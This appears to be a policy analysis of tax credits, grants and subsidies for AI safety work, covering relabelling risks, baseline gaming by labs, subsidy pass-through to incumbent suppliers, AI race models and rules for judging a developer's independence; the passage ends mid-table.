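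*Racing to Safety*, by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, proposes a broader plan. It combines a credit for safety research, a tax incentive for customers who buy secure AI products, and the recapture of tax benefits from unsafe developers, with the recovered money going to public safety research. A 2025 draft by Eyal and Arbel, *Tax Levers For A Safer AI Future*, also included escalating tax penalties as a separate mechanism, but the abstract of the published article no longer lists them.

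According to Narotzki, qualifying spending under the draft would cover alignment research, testing against malicious attacks, interpretability (working out how a model reaches its answers) and training staff in secure design. Developers could also write off safety investments faster. Customers would get their credit for products that meet standards from bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

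Arbel says that the plan includes attestation and audit mechanisms to separate real safety work from capability work. Attestation generally means a formal statement, from the company or an outside assessor, that a claim is accurate. A summary of the draft on Arbel's website describes three checks: the IRS would draw on its experience of judging research claims, developers would have to supply detailed safety documentation, and officials would use industry benchmarks as these emerged. The first two are ordinary tax practice and depend on documents the claimant writes. The third check is weaker than it sounds because scores on many safety benchmarks rise whenever a model becomes more capable. According to the draft, tax officials may lack the expertise and might need retraining or outside help.

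Recapture wouldn't fill this gap, because under the draft a developer loses its benefits when its AI causes a significant safety failure. A lab could mislabel half its claim and keep the money as long as it avoided accidents, while a lab that did everything it promised would have to repay after an unlucky failure.

### How $15 million of new work can cost $35 million

Suppose a lab spent $100 million on safety last year and reports $140 million this year. Of the $40 million increase, $25 million pays for work the lab was already doing but used to book as product development, and only $15 million pays for new work.

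| What a 25% credit covers | Cost to the government | Cost per dollar of new work |
|---|---|---|
| All reported spending ($140 million) | $35 million | $2.33 |
| The reported increase ($40 million) | $10 million | 67 cents |
| The real increase ($15 million), if auditors catch the relabelling | $3.75 million | 25 cents |

Most of the cost of a credit on all safety spending is the $25 million paid for last year's level of work, which the lab would have done anyway. A credit on only the increase avoids that cost, but the government still pays $6.25 million for relabelled work, which is now more than half of the bill. This design may even encourage relabelling, since the lab earns the credit only if its reported spending grows, and relabelling existing work is the cheapest way to do that.

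These figures assume that the lab would have done none of the new work without the credit. If it would have done $10 million of the $15 million anyway, each additional dollar of safety work costs three times as much: $7 if the credit covers all spending, $2 if it covers the reported increase, and 75 cents if auditors catch the relabelling.

A credit for safety spending above a baseline can reward a lab even as safety shrinks as a share of its research budget. This is a serious worry with AI labs because they grow so fast. Suppose a lab's research budget doubles from $1 billion to $2 billion while its safety spending rises from $100 million to $140 million. The lab earns the credit because its safety spending is well above its baseline, even though safety has fallen from 10% of the budget to 7%.

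### How a lab can move its baseline

If exceeding the baseline qualifies all of a lab's safety spending for the credit, the lab can report $100 million one year, $100.1 million the next and $100.2 million the year after. It would collect about $25 million a year for almost no extra work.

A credit only for increases in safety spending prevents that, but a lab can still manipulate it. Under such a credit, a lab that spends a steady $100 million a year on safety should receive nothing.

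- **Shifting dates.** The lab pays some computing bills in December instead of January, or the reverse, so that it books $60 million in one year and $140 million in the next. It earns 25% of the $80 million rise, or $20 million, every second year.
- **Starting low.** In the last year before the scheme begins, it books $40 million of its safety work as ordinary research. A year later it books the same work as safety and collects $10 million.
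- **Starting afresh.** It moves the safety team into a new company with no spending history. The whole $100 million now counts as an increase, which is worth $25 million.

Averaging over three years would cut the gain from shifting dates to about $13 million every second year. One method of calculating the existing US research credit already uses a three-year average, according to Compute Law Blog. Congress could take the first baseline from years before anyone proposed the credit, although many labs may not have kept separate safety accounts then. To address the use of a new company, the existing credit has an affiliation rule that treats companies under more than 50% common ownership as one taxpayer, but Northgate, the cloud company in the earlier example, would escape that rule with its 49% stake in Pell.

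A moving baseline also weakens the incentive for an honest lab. If a growing lab spends an extra $10 million this year, it earns $2.5 million more in credit, but next year's baseline rises by $10 million and its credit falls by $2.5 million. The lab gains only the use of $2.5 million for a year, which is worth about $230,000 at an interest rate of 10%, so the 25% credit becomes a 2.3% subsidy. The first US research credit, in 1981, had a milder version of this flaw because its baseline was the average of the previous three years' spending. In 1989 Congress replaced that average with a base tied to the company's revenue.

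An AI credit could similarly reward a lab for raising the share of its research budget that goes to safety. The fast-growing lab above would then earn nothing, and a real increase this year wouldn't count against a lab next year. But a lab could still earn the credit by relabelling, because reclassifying $25 million of other research as safety raises the share as much as actually moving $25 million into safety work.

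### Chinese manufacturers at the tax threshold

The best measurement of how much relabelling a government should expect comes from *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which studies a programme called InnoCom. The programme cuts the tax rate on profits from 25%, the ordinary rate since 2008, to 15% for companies that spend a minimum share of sales on research. The minimum is 6% for small companies, 4% for medium ones and 3% for large ones.

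Economists call a jump like this a notch. A large company with sales of 300 million yuan and profits of 20 million pays the normal tax rate if it spends 8.9 million yuan on research. If it spends 9 million, it qualifies for the lower rate and saves 2 million in tax, twenty times the extra spending. ARI's hurdle would create the same kind of jump.

Chen and colleagues used tax records for about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Companies clustered just above the threshold for their own size, not at those for other sizes. Large foreign-owned companies, which had their own low tax rates until 2008, began to cluster only after losing them. From the size of the clusters, the researchers estimated that the programme had raised reported research in 2011 by 25% among the large companies near the threshold, 17% among medium ones and 10% among small ones.

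To find out how much of this was real, the study looked at companies' administrative expenses. Chinese companies record research as part of these expenses, alongside items such as office salaries and business travel. If a company relabels a manager's salary as research, its other administrative expenses fall by the same amount. Those other expenses dropped suddenly at each threshold. For large companies, the drop was 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the research they needed to report.

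That drop suggests relabelling, but companies choose whether to join the programme, and those that join may differ from those that don't. So Chen and colleagues built a model in which each company weighs the cost of real research against the cost of relabelling, and they fitted it to the data. They estimate that relabelling accounts for 24.2% of reported research. They acknowledge that some of the fall in other expenses could have legitimate causes, such as companies moving resources into research or recording it more carefully.

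Three-quarters of the reported research was therefore real. But the Chinese programme had safeguards that an American AI credit might lack. Companies had to pass a special audit, and sales tax records made it hard to invent expenses. It is also easier to tell an office salary from research than to tell capability work from safety work.

Chen and colleagues also found that a notch can be better value than an ordinary credit when relabelling is easy. A notch lets the tax authority concentrate its auditors on the few companies that apply, rather than spread them across every company that claims an ordinary credit. This advantage matters less for AI, because so few companies train the most advanced models that a government could audit them all under either design.

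### Random checks in the United Kingdom

The UK gives companies tax relief for research of almost any kind, at a cost of £8.0 billion in the year to March 2026, according to the *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) of HMRC, the UK tax authority. HMRC first estimated error and fraud in the 2020–21 claims at £336 million, then raised the figure to £1.13 billion after examining a random sample of claims, according to the Chartered Institute of Taxation's *Action on R&D error and fraud vital* (2023).

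The following year was worse, with HMRC estimating that 17.6% of the money paid for 2021–22 went on claims that broke the rules. TaxWatch's *Are small businesses tax dodgers or tax victims?* blames a policy of paying first and checking later. It describes football clubs that claimed for players' salaries by saying the players were taking part in nutritional research, and a business that claimed for installing a fridge. Agents working on commission sent in thousands of implausible claims.

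HMRC then tightened the rules and checked more claims. The rate of fraud and error fell to 9.9% for 2022–23 (Bloomberg Tax, *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks*, 2025) and to an estimated 5.9%, or £481 million, for 2024–25 (BDO, *Is HMRC's progress in tackling fraud and error in R&D claims actually a success?*). But the government's auditor still qualified its opinion on the 2025–26 accounts because of material fraud and error in the research reliefs (National Audit Office, *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26 accounts*).

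HMRC's caseworkers found that about half the R&D tax relief claims they checked at random broke the rules, but fewer than a tenth showed signs of fraud. Large companies also complied much better than small ones. In 2021–22 the error rate was 25.8% in the scheme for small and medium-sized companies and 4.6% in the other scheme, which large companies mostly used.

So a government that pays leading AI labs might see fewer bad claims than one that pays thousands of small companies. But the UK figures don't account for additionality. HMRC counts a claim for genuine research as correct even if the company would have done the research anyway. Its caseworkers also had an easier job than reviewers of AI safety claims would, since questioning a claim about a fridge takes no advanced training.

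### Rare diseases with large markets

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel model their research credit on the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983. Under the Act, a company that develops a drug for a rare disease, usually one with fewer than 200,000 American patients, gets a tax credit for its clinical trials, originally 50% and 25% since 2018. The company also gets seven years in which no competitor may sell the same drug for the same disease. Regulators have since approved hundreds of orphan drugs. Arbel argues that drug companies already had plenty of money and the credit changed where they spent it, and that AI safety needs the same kind of change.

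The weak point is that the government grants orphan status to a drug for a particular disease, and the same drug may have other uses. AbbVie's Humira was first sold in 2002 to treat rheumatoid arthritis, which affects more than a million Americans. It later won orphan status for several rarer conditions, including a childhood form of arthritis, and for years it was the best-selling drug in the world. A company may also try to split a common disease into subgroups of fewer than 200,000 patients each, which critics call salami slicing. The regulator now asks for a medical reason why the drug would suit only the subgroup.

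Companies can also gain eligibility by timing their applications. In March 2020 the drug company Gilead obtained orphan status for remdesivir as a Covid-19 treatment, because the United States still had fewer than 200,000 cases. Gilead gave up the status two days later, after a public outcry.

Even if no company games the subsidy, it can continue after it is no longer needed. The law professor Sean Tu found that orphan drugs earn companies almost as much as drugs for the general public, according to WVU Today's *WVU research shows how much pharmaceutical companies are capitalizing on rare drug incentives* (2023). *The Orphan Drug Act at 35* (Bagley, Berger and colleagues, 2019) concludes that the most profitable price for a new orphan drug has probably risen since the act passed. As that price rises, companies would develop more of these drugs without help, so the credit achieves less.

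Several reformers therefore want to recover money from companies whose orphan drugs succeed commercially. One Percent Steps' *Reforming the Orphan Drug Act* (2021) proposes recovering the credit on drugs whose earnings suggest it was never needed. The Incidental Economist's *A congressional inquiry into orphan drugs* would end a drug's protection once the drug reaches more patients than the threshold allows. Eyal-Cohen, who also signs her work as Eyal, seems to share the concern. Her CV (Eyal, 2026) lists a paper in progress called "Clawing Back the Orphan Drug Windfall".

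AI safety research can turn out to be just as profitable. Training a model on human ratings of its answers grew partly out of alignment research, and it helped turn language models into chatbots that people would pay for. A credit for that research in 2020 would have subsidised one of the most valuable techniques in the industry. Such a credit would be hard to recover later because nobody knows what share of a chatbot's revenue comes from one training method, whereas a government can look up Humira's sales revenue.

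### What counts as safety in the accounts

An AI safety credit would probably borrow its list of costs from the existing US research credit. *Research Credit Audits* (Tax Notes Federal, 2026) lists those costs as wages, supplies, research by outside contractors, and rented computers. A lab would have to decide how much of each cost was for safety.

A lab might spend $200 million on a training run in which 5% of the data teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. It could claim $10 million, the cost of processing that data. It could claim much more by arguing that the model has to exist before anyone can test its safety. A sceptical auditor might allow nothing, because business customers insist on these refusals and the lab would have trained the model that way anyway. All three answers are defensible, so the credit could range from zero to $50 million.

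Wages are also hard to attribute to safety work. Bloomberg Government's *Can Soaring Tech Salaries Still Qualify for R&D Tax Credits?* explains that the existing credit has no limit on pay, so a salary of several million dollars can qualify if the work does. A researcher who earns $10 million and reports spending half their time on interpretability would add $5 million to the claim, and may be the only person who knows whether that share is accurate.

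Computing is often the largest qualifying expense for an AI start-up. Compute Law Blog notes that computers qualify only if somebody else owns and operates them. A start-up that rents from a cloud company could therefore claim, while a cloud company that ran the same experiment in its own data centre could not. This appears to favour start-ups, but a cloud company could agree a high price for computing with a developer it partly owns, and the government would pay a quarter of it.

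ARI's eight areas make it harder to separate safety spending from ordinary business spending. Protecting a model from hackers is ordinary computer security, and research on how people work with AI is close to product design. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI taxes should fit the specific harm they are meant to address, and the same seems right for credits. A narrower credit could pay for testing by outside laboratories, access for independent researchers, and computing that a lab sets aside and logs for safety experiments. It would not cover safety work that is part of ordinary training, which may be the most useful kind.

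Eyal and Arbel take the other side of this trade-off in a 2025 draft, proposing to start with broad categories that officials can verify and refine them later. They argue that waiting for perfect measures favours capability work in the meantime. This is reasonable as long as someone does refine the categories, but companies that have built their budgets around a broad definition will lobby to keep it.

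More detailed records would help auditors detect relabelled spending. Larger companies that claim the US research credit now have to itemise their costs, according to Thomson Reuters. If AI labs did the same for safety and for all their other research, an auditor could use the Chinese method and look for other costs that fall just as safety spending rises. There are too few labs for statistical analysis, and growth in a lab's total budget could hide the fall, but an auditor could still ask why engineers had moved from the product team to the safety team if their work appeared unchanged.

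### Would a lab bother to cheat?

A lab can turn a 25% safety credit into profit by claiming it for work it already does. Arbel argues that diverting a safety subsidy would be irrational, partly because labs already have every reason to invest in capability. He may well be right that the credit wouldn't lead a lab to start an extra capability project, but the government can lose its money without that happening.

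The calculation a tax department would make is fairly simple. Suppose a lab relabels an amount R under a 25% credit. There is a probability p that the IRS finds out, in which case the lab repays the credit with a 20% penalty, the usual rate for a careless claim. The lab also loses an amount L in damage to its reputation. Its expected gain is

0.25R × (1 − 1.2p) − pL

With R at $25 million and a one-in-five chance of detection, the lab's expected gain from cheating is $4.75 million before counting damage to its reputation. Cheating pays unless that damage exceeds $23.75 million. If reputation didn't matter, cheating would pay unless the chance of detection were above 83%.

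So the argument depends on reputation. Gilead's retreat shows that public anger can make a large company reverse a decision within days, and an AI lab that recruits people who care about safety has a lot to lose from a scandal over its safety spending. But Gilead's conduct was public, while American tax returns are confidential, and the public rarely hears when the IRS rejects part of a claim. The government could publish what each developer claims and how much of it auditors reject. ARI's publication duty covers research findings but not the claims.

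The training run above could support a claim of $10 million or $200 million, so a lab could choose the larger figure without inventing an expense or thinking of itself as cheating. The low error rate among large British companies suggests that outright false claims would be uncommon in AI too. It is weak evidence about how often labs would read a vague definition generously, because doing so may be legal.

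### Companies with no profit to tax

Most tax credits can reduce a company's tax bill to zero but no further. Suppose Google and a start-up each earn a $10 million safety credit. Google uses it at once. The start-up is losing money and owes no tax, so it has to save the credit until it makes a profit. The existing US research credit lets companies carry unused amounts forward for 20 years. If the start-up becomes profitable after eight years, its credit is worth about $4.7 million in today's money at an interest rate of 10%. If it fails before then, the credit is worth nothing. Some young companies can set part of the research credit against payroll taxes instead, but only up to $500,000 a year.

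A non-refundable credit most clearly benefits profitable technology groups that develop AI alongside other businesses. OpenAI, though an incumbent, lost billions of dollars in 2025 and would have had to wait to use the credit, as loss-making start-ups would. A profitable group that owns at least 80% of a loss-making lab can generally file a joint tax return with it and use the lab's new credits immediately. A start-up could therefore get cash for its future safety work sooner by selling itself to such a group than by staying independent, which is the opposite of what a scheme to support independent developers should encourage.

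ARI's memo doesn't address this, but Haykel suggests in a footnote that the credit could be refundable or transferable. With a refundable credit, the government pays the start-up $10 million in cash. If the credit is transferable, the start-up can sell it to any profitable company, perhaps for $9 million, and the buyer keeps the difference.

Cash payments also attract bad claims. The British scheme with the 25.8% error rate offered generous cash payments to small loss-making companies. A refundable AI credit would need checks before payment, so start-ups would have to wait for the money. As a compromise, the government could pay a company up to a few million dollars a year in cash, once an agency had approved its project, and let it carry larger amounts forward. That would give small developers most of the benefit and limit the cost of a false claim.

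### Grants instead of credits

At that point the credit closely resembles a grant. An agency reviews a grant proposal before funding it, so it can ask what the applicant would do without the money. A grant needs no baseline, and universities and charities can apply even though they pay no income tax. Congress.wiki's *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through Safe AI Research Grants* describes a bill in the House of Representatives that would create such grants for work on safer AI models. The site's summary also warns that industry could influence the standards the bill would produce.

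Tu made a similar case about medicine in an interview with Douglas, arguing that doubling the budget of the National Institutes of Health, which funds university research, would produce far more innovation than tax breaks for drug companies. The argument is weaker for AI, because some safety research needs the most advanced models and a great deal of computing, and the leading labs control both. A grant programme could require any lab it funded to give outside researchers access to them.

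Grants don't guarantee additional safety spending either. If an agency pays $15 million for a project that a lab had already planned to fund, the lab can spend its own $15 million on something else. Applicants also usually know more about the field than the officials who choose among their proposals, and a large lab can afford to hire people who write good proposals.

Backing whichever developer seems most careful may not solve this. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen et al., 2023) modelled subsidies in a race between developers and found that helping a much more safety-conscious developer often improves safety, but helping one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals can often reduce it. An agency would therefore have to judge how much safer one lab was than another, using documents that the labs had supplied. A grant for a specific piece of research, with results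 that other developers can use, requires less confidence in the lab that receives it.

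## How pricing and competition change who benefits from a subsidy

A government can pay the right developer for the right work and still enrich someone else, because suppliers change their prices when their customers have more to spend. Suppose a hospital pays an AI supplier $10 for every thousand patient summaries, and the government offers to cover $2 of that. Who benefits depends on whether the supplier then raises its price.

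| Supplier's new fee | Hospital pays | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $8 | The hospital keeps the whole $2 |
| $11 | $9 | The hospital and the supplier gain $1 each |
| $12 | $10 | The supplier takes the whole $2 |
| $13 | $11 | The supplier gains $3, including $1 from the hospital |

The split depends mostly on who can easily leave the deal. A hospital will keep most of the $2 if it has five good suppliers to choose from, but little if it can't easily leave its current one. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* cites Collinson and Ganong (2018), who found that a uniform increase in rent vouchers raised rents but hardly improved the homes.

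The hospital could end up paying $11, as in the last row of the table, only if the subsidy made the supplier change its whole strategy. For a monopolist that cares only about today's profit, a $2 subsidy works like a $2 cut in costs, and lower costs never make it worth charging customers more.

### When an incumbent gives up its low price

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* describes how that could happen. It models an incumbent developer, a "deployer" that adapts the incumbent's AI into a product, and an entrant that offers a rival AI in the second of two periods. Pell would be the deployer if it built its hospital software on Northgate's AI.

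In the first period, the incumbent chooses a high or a low fee and decides how open to be. Openness covers anything that makes its AI cheaper to adapt, such as documentation, tools or a downloadable copy of the model. The deployer gains experience as it works, which makes the incumbent's AI cheaper to adapt next time but doesn't help with the entrant's. Openness has a drawback for the incumbent, because some of what it publishes also makes the entrant's AI easier to adapt. When both developers charge the low fee in the second period, the deployer stays with the incumbent if

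strength of learning × first-period adaptation work ≥ incumbent's openness

The incumbent's best strategy depends on how strong this learning is:

- **Harvest**, when learning is weak: charge the high fee, be fully open and let the deployer leave later.
- **Defend**, when learning is stronger: charge the high fee but restrict openness, so that the deployer stays.
- **Dominate**, when learning is strongest: charge the low fee to build up the deployer's experience, which lets the incumbent be more open without losing it.

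Now the government pays part of the fee for every unit the deployer uses. The deployer uses more units, and the incumbent has a stronger reason to charge the high fee because it collects that fee on each extra unit.

If the incumbent only slightly prefers Defend to Harvest, a small subsidy makes it switch to Harvest. The fee stays the same and the AI becomes fully open. Both developers, the deployer and the users gain, before counting what the government spends.

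The harmful case is an incumbent that was only just choosing Dominate and now switches to Defend. In the paper's example the low fee is 0.8, the high fee is 2.5 and the subsidy is 0.5. With a learning strength of 0.185, its formulas give these results:

| | No subsidy | Subsidy of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent's first-period fee | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| What the deployer pays | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Openness (maximum 1.5) | 0.64 | 0.38 |
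| Adaptation work, first period | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Adaptation work, second period | 8.6 | 8.1 |

The government spends about 5.1 over the two periods. The incumbent's profit rises by 2.1, the deployer's falls by 3.0, and users get a worse product.

By the same formulas, the harmful switch happens only if the strength of learning is between about 0.180 and 0.187, in a range from 0 to about 0.26. The helpful switch happens only between 0.050 and 0.066. At all other values in that range, the incumbent leaves its fee alone and the deployer keeps the whole subsidy.

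That last result is too optimistic because the incumbent in this model can choose between only two fees. A real supplier could raise its fee by 10%, and would probably capture part of the subsidy in most cases. So the model is good evidence that a subsidy can backfire badly, but it doesn't show that such cases are common, and it tends to miss smaller losses.

### Subsidies for computing

Some governments subsidise computing instead of usage. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) reports that Beijing spends 100 million yuan a year on computing subsidies for companies that offer large-model services, and covers up to 30% of their costs. Shenzhen spends 500 million yuan and covers up to half.

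Their model has one provider and two competing firms that build products on its AI. The firms pay the provider for fine-tuning, which means training the AI further on their own data, and for every query their customers make. The government covers part of the provider's fine-tuning costs. The provider then cuts its price for fine-tuning, the firms do more of it, and their better products attract more queries. This lets the provider charge more per query.

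The provider always profits from the subsidy. The firms lose when computing is expensive, because they buy so little fine-tuning that a lower price for it saves them little. They also have to prepare more data and pay the higher price on every query.

To illustrate the size of the effect with these formulas, suppose price competition and quality competition each have a strength of 1, base quality is 0, the data cost is 1, the computing cost is 5, and the government pays for half of the computing. For every $100 the government spends, the provider gains about $61 and consumers gain about $46, while the two firms together lose about $3. The loss is only 1% of the firms' profit, but it means the subsidy would fail a government that hoped to strengthen them.

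Consumers always gain from the subsidy, but they gain more than the government spends only if computing and data preparation are cheap enough and the subsidy rate is not too high.

The provider has no rival in this model. If the firms could fine-tune with a competitor instead, the provider would find it harder to raise the price per query. The result therefore applies best to small developers that depend on a single incumbent.

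### What subsidies do to safety

Neither of these models includes safety. The extra work makes products better, but not necessarily safer. Tsoy's model does include safety, with a provider and the businesses that rent its AI both paying for safety training.

Each business aims for a certain total amount of safety training and does whatever the provider hasn't done. If the provider does more, the businesses do less and the total stays the same. While the businesses are still investing, a modest subsidy to the provider adds no safety, so the government should pay the businesses instead. Once the provider does so much that the businesses stop, only a subsidy to the provider increases safety.

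The total that the businesses aim for is

(βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ is the cost of a unit of safety training, b is the cost of accidents, β is how quickly training reduces that cost, and A is how strongly a business's profit depends on its costs. If β is 1, doubling the training halves the accident costs. A 25% subsidy to the businesses then raises the total by about 15%, since 1/√0.75 is roughly 1.15.

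This is encouraging, but Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk and assumes that regulators can enforce their rules perfectly. Businesses in the model invest in safety because accidents cost them money, so the model is a poor guide to harms that fall on third parties. It also assumes that every subsidised dollar pays for real safety training, so businesses cannot relabel other spending as safety training.

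Developers may also respond to better safety by moving faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing towards AI that surpasses human scientists. At first, each lab puts 5% of its computing into safety and 50% into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. The 75% is an input taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so changes in the risk matter more than its level.

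If every lab has to put 25% of its computing into safety, the chance of catastrophe falls to 54%. But the labs also raise capability research to 75%, which is all their remaining computing. They can do this only because Gan leaves out the revenue from serving customers, so the modeled response is probably too large. In a separate calculation, Gan makes safety research more productive, and the labs speed up in response, which cancels 26% to 34% of the gain.

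### Does helping a challenger increase the risk?

Several models of AI races suggest that strengthening independent developers, as the hospital scheme is meant to do, could be dangerous, because a stronger challenger gives all developers a reason to hurry.

Jensen et al. model two developers that buy computing and divide it between performance and safety. The better a developer's performance relative to its rival's, the more likely it is to win. The odds that it avoids causing a disaster are

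s = A × (safety computing)^α × (performance)^(−θ)

Here A is how productive safety work is, α is how well safety improves with more computing, and θ is how much harder an AI becomes to make safe as its performance improves. Performance grows with computing raised to the power β. If a developer doubles both kinds of computing, its safety odds change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ).

Suppose α and β are both one-half and the odds start at 10 to 1 against a disaster. Cheaper computing for everybody would worsen the odds to about 8.4 to 1 if θ is 1.5, but improve them to about 11.9 to 1 if θ is 0.5. Cheaper computing could therefore make AI safer or more dangerous, depending on θ, which is very hard to measure.

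A modest subsidy to the more careful of two developers can be worse than either a very large one or none at all. The other developer falls behind and may cut corners to keep up, which raises the overall risk unless the careful developer becomes safe enough to compensate. A very large subsidy avoids this problem because the rival can no longer compete, leaving the winner free to concentrate on safety.

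The result also depends on what "careful" means. Jensen et al. mostly use it for a developer that believes safety is hard to achieve. In that case, subsidising a much more careful developer is reliably the better choice when only the winner can cause a disaster, but not when the loser can too. If "careful" instead means that a developer expects to lose more from a disaster, subsidising the less careful developer is often better, because the careful one won't sacrifice as much safety when it falls behind.

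These findings come from numerical tests of a model with two developers, neither of which can leave the race. The subsidy makes computing cheaper for any purpose, so the model doesn't cover a payment that developers can spend only on safety.

The number of competitors also matters. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies racing to build AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread across more companies, more of it goes into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number, companies keep racing even though they expect success to leave them worse off, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

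Giving each company more resources always brings the technology sooner. It can also improve safety when there are few companies, but the effect on risk reverses once the number of companies passes a critical point. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

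Incumbents would benefit greatly from having fewer rivals and receiving a subsidy. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) notes that critics have warned of government intervention that mainly protects incumbents and their profits. A conclusion that favors incumbents can still be correct, but the assumptions behind it deserve a close look.

Gan's model gives a clearer view of how another competitor changes a lab's decision. A lab accepts one more month of delay only if this reduces its total hazard, a measure of accumulated risk, by at least

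N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate. The first term grows with N because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds. In the second term, κ is how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. Each new lab adds another rival from which a lab could win that share.

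| Labs | Hazard reduction needed to accept a month's delay | Computing spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |

In this version, the number of labs doesn't affect the danger at a given speed. If each new lab adds its own danger, labs may each race less hard as their number grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

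The results of these race models depend largely on two assumptions, that finishing first brings a large prize and that a newcomer can compete for it. Neither fits Pell very well if it sells record-keeping software to hospitals and its model is a year behind the best, so no leading lab would speed up because of Pell. Racing becomes a serious worry if Pell can spend the scheme's money on training a frontier model, so the scheme could fund safety work and hospital products but not frontier training.

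The link between more rivals and more risk is less clear in other models. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can cause a race to the bottom, but can also cause too little entry because companies wait to learn from their rivals' experiments. The race to the bottom is more likely when the companies' technologies are similar. This suggests that a challenger with its own technical approach is less likely to set off such a race than one that copies the incumbents.

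In the two-company model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, racing and going at a safe pace can both be stable outcomes when the danger is moderate, so two companies may do either depending on what each expects of the other. The race models are a good reason to be wary of subsidising another frontier lab, but a much weaker reason to deny help to a small developer with a safer product for hospitals.

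### How to stop the benefit from leaking away

A price cap is the most direct remedy. If Northgate can charge at most $10, the hospital pays no more than $8 after the subsidy. A cap at the low fee would also prevent the harmful switch in the foundation-model example, because the incumbent's best remaining choice would be to keep the deployer and become slightly more open. But *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* warns that an incumbent under a price cap might restrict openness instead, and it leaves the effect of such conditions open. Under a cap, Northgate could also swap in a smaller, cheaper model.

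Price caps also go out of date quickly. If falling costs would have brought the fee down to $6 anyway, Northgate could charge $8, keep the whole subsidy and stay well under the cap. The government would have to compare Northgate's fee with what similar unsubsidised customers pay, and update the comparison regularly.

Requiring openness has the opposite weakness. An incumbent that must be fully open can no longer lock in the deployer, so it loses its reason to offer a low initial fee. The deployer gets better tools but pays more for them, and may do less adaptation work than before.

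The government could pay for outcomes instead of usage, for instance by giving Pell $10 million if independent testers find that its error rate has fallen by half. Pell then earns nothing by spending more on computing, and Northgate gains less by raising its price per unit. But suppliers often negotiate with each customer. If Pell can earn the $10 million only with Northgate's computing, and the two have equal bargaining power, Northgate can negotiate for about $5 million of it. Outcome payments are also hard to use for catastrophes, since a developer can take serious risks for years before one happens.

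A non-discrimination duty would make Northgate charge subsidised and unsubsidised customers the same price. It works best when few customers receive the subsidy. If subsidised customers account for 5% of Northgate's sales, raising the price for everyone would annoy the other 95% and probably lose money. If they account for 60%, Northgate may raise the price for everyone.

Something like this happened in the United States, where Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, based what it paid for a drug on the average private price. Duggan and Scott Morton (2006) found that when Medicaid's share of a drug's sales was 10 percentage points higher, the drug's average price was 7% to 10% higher. A purchase mandate that covered most hospitals could create the same incentive.

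Portability makes deployers harder to overcharge because they can switch to another developer. A downloadable model isn't enough if the deployer's tests, software connections and know-how work with only one developer's AI. A government could pay for shared tests and connections that work with several developers' AI, then check whether experience with one makes another cheaper to adapt. However, incumbents offer low introductory fees partly because they hope to keep the customer, and in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* this strategy can disappear once experience carries over to a rival. With portability, deployers might therefore pay more in the first year but less in later years.

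If a publicly owned data centre offered Pell the same service for $6 million a year, Northgate could not charge Pell much more than that, even if Pell never switched. Pell could credibly threaten to switch only if the centre had spare capacity and suitable chips. The centre would also have to ration its cheap computing, and a large allocation for training frontier models could intensify the race that Jensen et al. describe. Reserving the machines for safety experiments and modest commercial products would reduce that danger.

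The government could go further and build AI itself. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public developer can improve outcomes in some cases, partly because private companies respond by slowing down. This depends on the public project staying cautious even when politicians want it to win. Whether a government builds AI or only rents out computing power, it has to buy chips. If it buys them all from one incumbent, that company can collect the subsidy by raising its prices.

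## Deciding whether a developer is independent of an incumbent

A government can cap an incumbent's prices, or offer small developers another source of computing, and still end up funding a company that the incumbent owns or directs. A scheme for independent developers therefore needs a rule for deciding whether a developer is affiliated with an incumbent. Officials can check how many of the developer's shares the incumbent holds, which is quick but easy to get around, or they can work out who runs the developer in practice, which requires reading its contracts and can take years.

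### Counting shares and looking for control

The simplest affiliation rule is a fixed cap on ownership. Until 2005, electric utilities could own no more than 50% of a power plant whose output utilities had to buy under PURPA, a US energy law. The limit, as quoted by the Securities and Exchange Commission in a later case, covered "any combination" of utilities and their holding companies, so two utilities couldn't avoid it by owning 30% each. Applying a cap takes little judgement, and applicants know beforehand whether they meet it.

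The European Union uses a sliding scale to decide which firms count as small or medium-sized. Such a firm has fewer than 250 staff, and the European Commission also limits its annual sales to €50 million or its balance sheet to €43 million. Under the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 6 May 2003* (2003), a firm has to add in the figures of companies tied to it:

- An owner with less than 25% of the capital and votes adds nothing.
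- An owner with 25% to 50% is a "partner" and adds a proportional part. If it holds 30% and has 2,000 staff, the firm must add 600.
- An owner with most of the votes, or with a dominant influence by contract, is "linked" and adds everything.

This works much like a 25% cap for large owners, because a quarter of a 1,000-person company's staff is already 250 people. Venture capital funds and universities can hold up to half of a firm without counting as partners, as long as they don't control it.

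The US Small Business Administration (SBA) uses a broader test when it decides who can bid for government contracts reserved for small firms. It treats two companies as affiliated if one has the power to control the other, even if it never uses that power (eCFR, *How does SBA determine affiliation?*). SBA weighs all the circumstances together, but some have their own thresholds.

| Test | A developer fails if | What gets through |
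|---|---|---|
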